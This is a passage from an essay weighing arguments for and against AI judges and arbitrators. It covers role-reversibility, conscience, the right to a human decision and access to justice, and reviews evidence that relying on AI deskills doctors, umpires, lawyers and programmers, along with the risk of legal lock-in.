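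One reply is that the monster's judgment contains the same reasons as the judge's, since the texts are identical. Tom can check those reasons against the law and appeal if they are wrong. Another reply is that a scientist could describe a judge's brain as cells firing, but this wouldn't show that the judge had no reasons. The monster has none because the story stipulates that it only matches patterns. The story doesn't show whether the same is true of language models, but researchers can at least test whether a model's answer changes when the legally relevant facts change and not otherwise.

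Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably not accept that test, since people can also describe a thermostat as if it had beliefs and desires. But if nothing a machine did could ever count as acting on reasons, the objection gives Tom very little reason to prefer a human judge who is more likely to wrongly rule against him.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) also look for a defence of human judgment that would hold however good machines become. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour this year could be the defendant next year. They call this role-reversibility, and think it makes a verdict a form of self-rule. A machine can't go to prison, so they think the legal system won't be ready for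 robot judges until it has robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) opposes AI judges but doubts this argument in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. Role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the aim is to stop people from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough that the legislators who approve the machine have to live under its decisions. The exchange of roles is also rather theoretical for many human judges, since few of them will ever face eviction.

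Brennan-Marquez and Henderson built their argument around criminal jury trials, and it is much weaker elsewhere. An arbitrator hired by two companies isn't exercising self-rule on behalf of fellow citizens. And when a court is merciful to an offender, the state gives up some punishment, but when an arbitrator is merciful to one party in a private dispute, the other pays for it.

### Conscience and codified justice

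The lawyer Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, lists six things people want from a judge: accuracy, fidelity to the law, no stake in the outcome, emotional discipline, speed and conscience. Machines can supply the first five, perhaps better than people. By conscience Ehrlich means the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a way around it. Civil judges sometimes avoid a harsh result, though seldom openly. They find an ambiguity in the statute or a difference from the awkward precedent, so the decision looks like ordinary legal reasoning. When the Californian appeal judge Anthony Kline openly refused to follow a precedent in 1997, a disciplinary commission began proceedings against him.

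The war-crimes experiment supports Ehrlich up to a point, since GPT-4o disregarded sympathy even when asked to consider it. But judges' consciences differ widely. Tasioulas cites a study of randomly assigned American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent. Both may have been following their consciences, and applicants assigned to the first judge would have had good reason to want a machine. A legislature can also write exceptions into the law. If the law says that owners who watch the work in silence lose the protection of a written-order clause, a machine can apply that exception to every such owner, whereas a judge guided by conscience might apply it only to the unpleasant ones.

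That remedy requires somebody to keep noticing where the rules work badly. Re and Solow-Niederman predict a drift from equitable to codified justice, which threatens the remedy because people used to uniform decisions may stop looking for exceptions. They also worry that AI judges might stay the same while society changes. Volokh would address this by replacing the machines every three years, with human evaluators choosing the new ones. This would let the law change, but if the evaluators had come to prefer codified justice, each new machine might be more rigid than the last.

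### Posner's coin

In his April 2026 lecture, Posner gave three reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School. First, the reasons a machine gives may not be the actual basis for its decision. Second, courts are complicated institutions, and judges respond to higher courts, other jurisdictions, and political and social pressure. Third, judicial opinions justify decisions in formal legal terms, but experience and social context also shape those decisions. Posner called this the "paradox of the official story". A model trained on the opinions may therefore learn to imitate judges' writing without learning how they reach decisions.

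If Posner is right about this gap, a machine would lose whatever judges do well but never write down, along with some of what they do badly. The unwritten part of judging includes a sense of when a witness's story is odd, and whatever accounts for the difference between the two asylum judges. The gap is therefore more a reason to find out what judges actually do before replacing them than a reason to keep them.

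Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The coin flip presumably stands for the choice a judge has to make when the law supports either result about equally. If a human makes that choice, other people can criticise the judge or try to change the judge's mind before the next case. Greater accuracy gives a machine no advantage in a true tie, because there is no correct answer to find.

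Others divide the work in a similar way. Ehrlich would keep human judges for cases in which the law leaves a clash of values unresolved, as constitutional cases often do. Even Volokh suggests that an all-human council could review an AI supreme court's decisions on the most divisive questions. For everyday disputes, a court could send a case to a human judge whenever the software gives different answers when run repeatedly. This would miss cases where the software always gives the same answer but good lawyers disagree, so the parties should also be able to argue that their case is close.

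### A right to a human decision

Courts could be designed to keep human judges for some cases. A right to a human decision would go further, because each person could insist on one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient. Human decisions aren't always more accurate. People do want to take part and to receive reasons, but governments make many serious decisions without giving reasons. The demand for individual treatment doesn't clearly favour humans, who also rely on generalisations. The last ground is the effect on society, such as giving more power to already powerful organisations. Huq shares that concern but doubts that individuals could do much about it by each deciding whether to invoke a right.

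Dignity can also be a reason to prefer a machine. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes Huq on how humiliating it can be to have a powerful stranger air one's flaws and judge them hastily. An impersonal machine might spare people that. Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective program for locating defective water pipes because of community pressure, and went back to human decisions that found far fewer of them.

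Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, made by a system that avoids flawed data and respects due process, privacy and equality. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is just as critical of the existing European right in Article 22 of the GDPR. Adams-Prassl concludes that the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

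These arguments don't justify robot judges, because Huq was mainly thinking of high-volume decisions such as welfare and bail. Huq considered machines unsuitable for questions with a moral element, and many court cases raise such questions. That view predates language models, which can now write a competent argument on either side of a moral question, but this ability doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should decide it.

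### When the alternative is no decision

The comparison so far has been between a machine and an available judge, but many people have no judge to hear their case. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that only 46 percent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. In richer countries, the obstacle is often cost.

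When a claim is worth less than the cost of a lawyer, a machine can be less accurate than a judge and still get far more people what they are owed. Suppose 1,000 builders each have a valid claim for 2,000 dollars, and 900 of them give up because a lawyer would cost more than that. Judges hear the other 100 claims and get 90 right, so 910 builders go unpaid. If all 1,000 could afford to use a machine that was right only 85 percent of the time, 150 would go unpaid.

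The argument is strong, but cheap decisions also attract bad claims. If 1,000 builders with worthless claims used the same machine, it would order 150 owners to pay money they didn't owe, and most of those owners would never have faced a claim before. The heaviest users might be companies that buy old debts, which already file in bulk, and few of the people they sue respond. Huq points out that automation makes each use of state power cheaper, so the cost of human decisions limits how often the state uses that power. Whether a cheap machine widens access to justice depends partly on who brings the cases and whether the other side can realistically answer.

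The argument also depends on a fixed shortage of judges, although governments could hire more or simplify procedures. Tasioulas observes that it is harder to persuade voters to support spending on courts than on health or security. A cheap machine could make this harder by removing the pressure to spend. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe a world in which the well-off keep human services while others get cheap approximations. If the machine were more accurate, the well-off would be paying extra for less accurate decisions. The danger is that officials will assume the machine is good enough because human courts are bad. Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise that inference in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations as well as accuracy.

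### Choosing a machine and having one imposed

Consent removes many of these objections. When the builder and the owner sign their contract, neither knows who will later have a complaint, so both have reason to want a decision-maker that is accurate and cheap. If they know what the machine is and could have refused it, they can give up the right to a judge who is accountable for the decision, just as people who choose arbitration give up most rights of appeal. Even if Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that a machine's output isn't a proper legal decision, two adults may still agree to use it to settle a debt.

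A customer who accepts a company's standard terms is in a different position, because the company takes part in thousands of disputes and can learn which program suits it. The experiment with consumer disputes showed that one version of a model can rule for the platform more often than another. A company free to choose between them would obviously prefer the version that favours it, and the customer wouldn't know there had been a choice. Refusing the clause may mean doing without the service or, for a worker, without the job. Companies can also pick friendly human arbitrators, but a program would have the same bias in every case.

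Volokh's suggestion that a consumer group and a business group approve the program together would deal with much of this if they retested it after every update, but it still wouldn't let an individual refuse. The American Arbitration Association's rule does, because both sides must accept the AI Arbitrator after the dispute has arisen, when each knows what is at stake. A company could offer its customers and workers the same choice. If the machine is as good and as cheap as the company believes, many of them should accept.

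### What the arguments would require

| Reason for a human | Where it is strongest | Would an appeal to a human be enough? | Would better machines remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines handle symbols without reasons | Every judgment, if it is right | No | No |
| Judges should be open to judgment themselves | Criminal trials | No | No |
| Mercy | Sentencing | Mostly, if the human can reduce any sentence | Disputed |
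| Someone should answer for the decision | Public courts | Mostly, if the human decides afresh | No |
| Conscience | Rules that produce unjust results | Mostly | Perhaps |
| Close calls | Clashes of values | Yes, if those cases reach the human | No |
| Stated reasons may be false | Every judgment | Partly | Yes |

Only the first two arguments, symbols and role-reversibility, would rule out a machine's decision altogether. The symbols argument would do so in every case but offers litigants little. The role-reversibility argument covers fewer cases but is stronger. Most of the others would allow a machine to decide first, as long as anyone who objected could get a real decision from a person. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing aid because the system had wrongly flagged her. A better program would help future applicants,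 but Taylor needed an official to look at her file, and eventually one did.

An appeal to a less accurate judge can still make decisions more accurate overall. Suppose the machine makes 100 decisions, five of them wrong, and 20 losing parties appeal to judges who are right 90 percent of the time. If four of the five wrong decisions are among those 20, the judges will on average correct 3.6 of them and wrongly overturn 1.6 of the 16 right ones, leaving three wrong decisions instead of five. If people appeal at random, on average only one of the 20 decisions will be wrong, and the total number of wrong decisions will rise to six. The appeal therefore improves accuracy only if losing parties have some idea of when the machine has made a mistake. The builder may well have some idea, having been there when the owner came out to watch the wall go up.

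## Would relying on machines weaken human judgement?

Relying on machines might weaken human judgement, but no known study has measured whether judges or arbitrators lose skill after working with AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors who search the bowel for growths, and the two main ones had conflicting results.

People who worry about this may have any of three problems in mind. An experienced arbitrator who has spent five years signing machine-written drafts might get worse at deciding the builder's claim alone. A young lawyer who has never had to dig through two hundred emails might never learn how. Both would be examples of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Practice could restore the arbitrator's skill, but the young lawyer would have none to restore. The third problem is that if software settles most disputes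 about written orders, judges might stop getting the cases through which they develop the law, and this could happen even if nobody were deskilled.

*Man and Machine*, the review of research on judges and risk scores, calls for studies that follow judges over time. Those would show whether judges overrule the machine less often as the years pass, but researchers would have to take the machine away and test the same judges to learn how well they decide without it. They have come closest to doing this in medicine.

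### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

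In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The true fall is probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. If people with decades of experience can get that much worse in three months, arbitrators should worry that relying on AI could weaken their judgement too.

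But the total number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients off their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether they hurried. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had started highest, as tends to happen when high rates are partly due to chance.

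The strongest reason for doubt is that with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The rate was still lower after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients, the records didn't give the reason for the examination.

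The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, the same as the drop in the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that this drop was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to be sure of a change that size. The number of advanced adenomas didn't change, which is harder to reconcile with lost skill, although larger growths are also easier to see.

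*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The six experienced Norwegians found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Three of them got better and three got worse. A true fall to about 23 percent would still fit these figures, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors kept all their skill. The AI also hadn't raised their detection rate, and they may never have relied on it.

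Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish result, if it is real, could be a lapse of attention that fades once doctors stop using AI. A court that used software for most cases and left a few to unaided judges would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. Even a temporary lapse could harm the litigants whose cases were left to those judges.

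*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points away from deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and want trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Umpires who know that a machine may check them

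Tennis offers evidence on the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides first and a machine can overrule the decision. From 2006, players could challenge an official's call and have the Hawk-Eye cameras check it. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the ball landed in both sets of matches, so the researchers could also check the accuracy of calls that nobody challenged.

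On balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line, the officials' error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. If the safety net had made them careless, it should have risen. But the kind of mistake changed. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres out, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 points from about 25 percent, while officials seem to have made fewer wrong "out" calls. A wrong "out" is more awkward to correct, because it stops the rally and the umpire then has to decide, in front of the crowd, whether the players must replay the point. Officials apparently leaned toward calling balls "in" for that reason. On the hardest calls, serves landing within 20 millimetres of a line, their error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32 percent.

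Something similar could happen to an arbitrator. If software flagged every award that relied on an informal email but never flagged a refusal, the arbitrator might gradually start refusing more claims like the builder's without becoming any less skilled.

The tennis officials never had to work without the machine after getting used to it. Almog and colleagues cite research that comes closer to testing for lost skill, on baseball umpires who had robot assistance for a time and then lost it. The umpires were more accurate with the help, and their performance declined significantly after it ended. But calling a pitch takes a fraction of a second, and it is unclear how far the result applies to someone who spends two days reading a file.

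### What drafting teaches

Lawyers get much of their training from ordinary casework. A junior lawyer or law clerk gets the builder's file, reads all the emails, looks up cases on written-order clauses and drafts a memo. Someone senior then crosses out half of it. After a few hundred files, the junior knows where to look for exceptions in a contract and which arguments fail when written out. Some of these juniors later become judges and arbitrators.

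Language models are good at legal drafting, so employers have good reason to hand it over to them. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 59 law students did drafting assignments, some with access to GPT-4. The students with access worked much faster, with little or no change in quality. But the experiment did not measure what the students learned by writing the documents.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning, though among programmers. They had 52 software developers work with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Those who had it scored 17 percent lower on a test of what they had learned, and on average they didn't finish significantly faster. They were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it, and finding errors is also the job of someone reviewing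 machine-written drafts. The study came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had little commercial reason to want this result.

How people use the assistant seems to matter. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that the loss was greatest among developers who used the AI passively. It also describes an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with AI assistants over four months did worse than others on linguistic, behavioural and brain measures. The brain measures deserve the least weight, since a person who does less of the work will show less brain activity. A junior lawyer who writes a draft and then asks the model to criticise it could well learn more than one who waits a week for a busy partner's comments.

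The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found a polyp in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI and 39.5 percent while using it. After the AI was removed, they did about as well as at the start, allowing for differences between patients. There was therefore no detectable lasting gain or loss in their skill, but several did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

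In law, any damage would take a long time to show. Lawyers usually practise for many years before they become judges, so for the next decade or more most new judges will have learned to draft without AI. A court could introduce AI now, see no decline in its judges' work and conclude too early that the worry was groundless.

### How courts could get stuck with old law

Even skilled judges can't develop the law if nobody thinks afresh about the relevant disputes. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that software could keep the law from changing even while humans still sign the decisions. In countries such as the United States and England, courts adapt much of the law one case at a time. A judge extends an old rule to cover a new situation, and later judges build on the decision or back away from it. Judges also change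 as they learn from experience, and younger ones replace those who retire.

Somebody has to decide in advance how a rule applies in order to put it into software. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Whichever version a city installed would become the speed limit in practice, although no court had chosen that reading.

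Crootof expects such a choice to be hard to undo. Officials will have paid for the system and built their routines around it, and whoever benefits from it will lobby to keep it. Many users won't realise that anyone made a choice. In principle a judge can overrule the software, but typically only in exceptional cases. When society changes, unfair results become common, so no single one looks exceptional. Judges who are out of practice, or trust the system too much, are also less likely to object.

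One reply is that software is easier to change than precedent. A higher court may wait years for a suitable case, while a programmer can change a rule overnight, and Volokh would replace AI judges every three years anyway. This reply is stronger now than in 2019, because developers can often change what a language model does by rewriting its instructions in ordinary English. Crootof answers that the system will stay out of date unless somebody has both a duty to update it and a budget for doing so.

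The Los Angeles court may soon find out who is right. Several judges there are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence, in debt cases, which would make manual review more expensive. The AI assistant for default judgments could make it affordable. But its developers split each legal requirement into smaller checks that reflect the court's practice in September 2025, so a new reading would need new checks and a new test of their accuracy. Worledge and colleagues treat lock-in as a problem they haven't solved.

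Being able to update a program quickly is only useful once somebody knows what to change. Suppose an owner answers a builder's message about extra work with a thumbs-up emoji. Some judges would call that a written order and others wouldn't, so losing parties would appeal and a higher court would eventually settle the question. A program would answer the same way every time, so the higher court would have no conflict to settle.

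The law doesn't need fresh reasoning in every dispute, however. Most building claims raise no new point of contract law. If judges heard the 20 claims in 1,000 that did and software handled the rest, the law could probably develop much as it does now, provided that somebody recognised those 20. Arbitration is a bigger problem, because awards set no precedent. If machines make arbitration much cheaper, more disputes will go there and fewer will reach a judge.

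### Models that learn from their own drafts

Language models could also reinforce old law through their training data. For example, suppose courts have decided 100 cases on whether an owner who silently watches the work loses the protection of a written-order clause, and the owner lost in 70. A model trained on those cases drafts the next 100 decisions, always following the majority view, and judges reverse the outcome in five. The owner has then lost 165 of 200 cases, or 82.5 percent. After another 100 cases decided in the same way, the figure is nearly 87 percent. The next model would be trained on decisions that make the question look almost settled, although nobody has offered a new argument since the first 100 cases.

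Crootof cites research on how human judges already copy from decisions that don't officially count as precedent, which can magnify mistakes over time. A judge who sees the same paragraph in forty decisions can tell that thirty-nine are copies, but a model may treat them as forty separate opinions unless its developers remove the duplicates. Removing them is harder when each draft uses different words.

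So far the loop is a prediction, and nobody appears to have measured it in court decisions. Courts could make it less likely by labelling machine-drafted decisions, so that developers can leave them out of training data or give them less weight. Labels wouldn't help much with private awards. The American Arbitration Association trained its system on its own awards, and the loop would start there if a later version learned from awards that an earlier version drafted.

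### A reviewer who is out of practice

Crootof mentions research on airline pilots, who got worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots arrived. Judges need to stay in practice mainly so that they can notice when a machine's draft is wrong. Emergencies are less of a concern for them than for pilots, who may suddenly need their skills in mid-air, because a court whose software fails can adjourn until someone repairs it.

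An arbitrator has to think of an argument to notice that a draft award omits it. Drafts save time largely by making such thinking unnecessary, so arbitrators who rely on them may lose the skill. This problem differs from automation bias, which a careful reviewer can avoid in a single case by checking properly, because a reviewer who has lost the skill may check for an hour and still not know what is missing.

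In the earlier example, a reviewer corrects 60 percent of wrong drafts and spoils 1 percent of right ones. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong and lack of practice cuts the correction rate to 30 percent, the share of wrong final decisions rises from 2.95 to 4.45 percent. The court would have trouble noticing, because the reviewer would now change about 2.5 percent of all drafts instead of 4 percent, and better software could cause the same drop. The reviewer may not notice either. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a warning from psychological research that AI assistants may weaken people's skills in ways those people can't detect.

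Some loss of skill is harmless. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A judge who no longer adds up invoices by hand can spend the time listening to the builder. They think this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is unavailable or misleading. In adjudication, unfortunately, those abilities include most of the ones people practise when drafting a decision.

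### Practice, tests and what they cost

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes lost skill as the easiest kind of deskilling to treat, at least in principle, because people can resume the practice that the machine displaced. A court could, for example, have judges decide a random tenth of its cases without AI.

Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how much the practice helps, which nobody knows. Suppose the out-of-practice reviewers above have 1,000 cases a year and get 10 percent wrong when they decide alone. If they review drafts in every case, about 45 decisions are wrong. If they decide 100 cases alone, and this restores their ability to correct 60 percent of the wrong drafts in the other 900, about 37 are wrong. But if practice brings them back only to 40 percent, about 46 are wrong, which is slightly worse than reviewing drafts in every case and takes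 the court many extra hours.

The arrangement is also hard on the people in the 100 cases, who get a less accurate decision so that everybody else's reviewer stays alert. Judges could practise on closed files instead, although they may take less care when nothing depends on the answer. Or they could write down their own decision in a random tenth of live cases before opening the draft. That would take more time, but every case would still get the machine's help.

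Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring people's performance with and without AI separately. For arbitrators, that would mean planting errors in some drafts and, once or twice a year, giving them an old file to decide without AI. Experts would have to prepare and mark the files. The results would be more reliable for a group than for any one person, since an arbitrator who catches six errors out of ten one year and four the next may just have been unlucky. Scores for individual judges would also be dangerous where the government wants an excuse to remove some of them. Courts should start testing before their judges get used to the software, because they can detect a decline only if they have earlier scores for comparison.

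Trainees need the practice more than judges do, but it is less clear who would pay for it. A law firm could make juniors write first drafts themselves for a year or two, but clients may refuse to pay for ten hours of work that software does in minutes. A firm that bears the cost may lose the trained lawyer to a competitor. Courts could do this more easily with their clerks, because they don't bill by the hour.

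Cases that judges decide without AI would also give higher courts new arguments and developers text that no model wrote, but only if the decisions are public. In a construction arbitration, the builder and the owner would have to agree to publish the award, and neither has much reason to.
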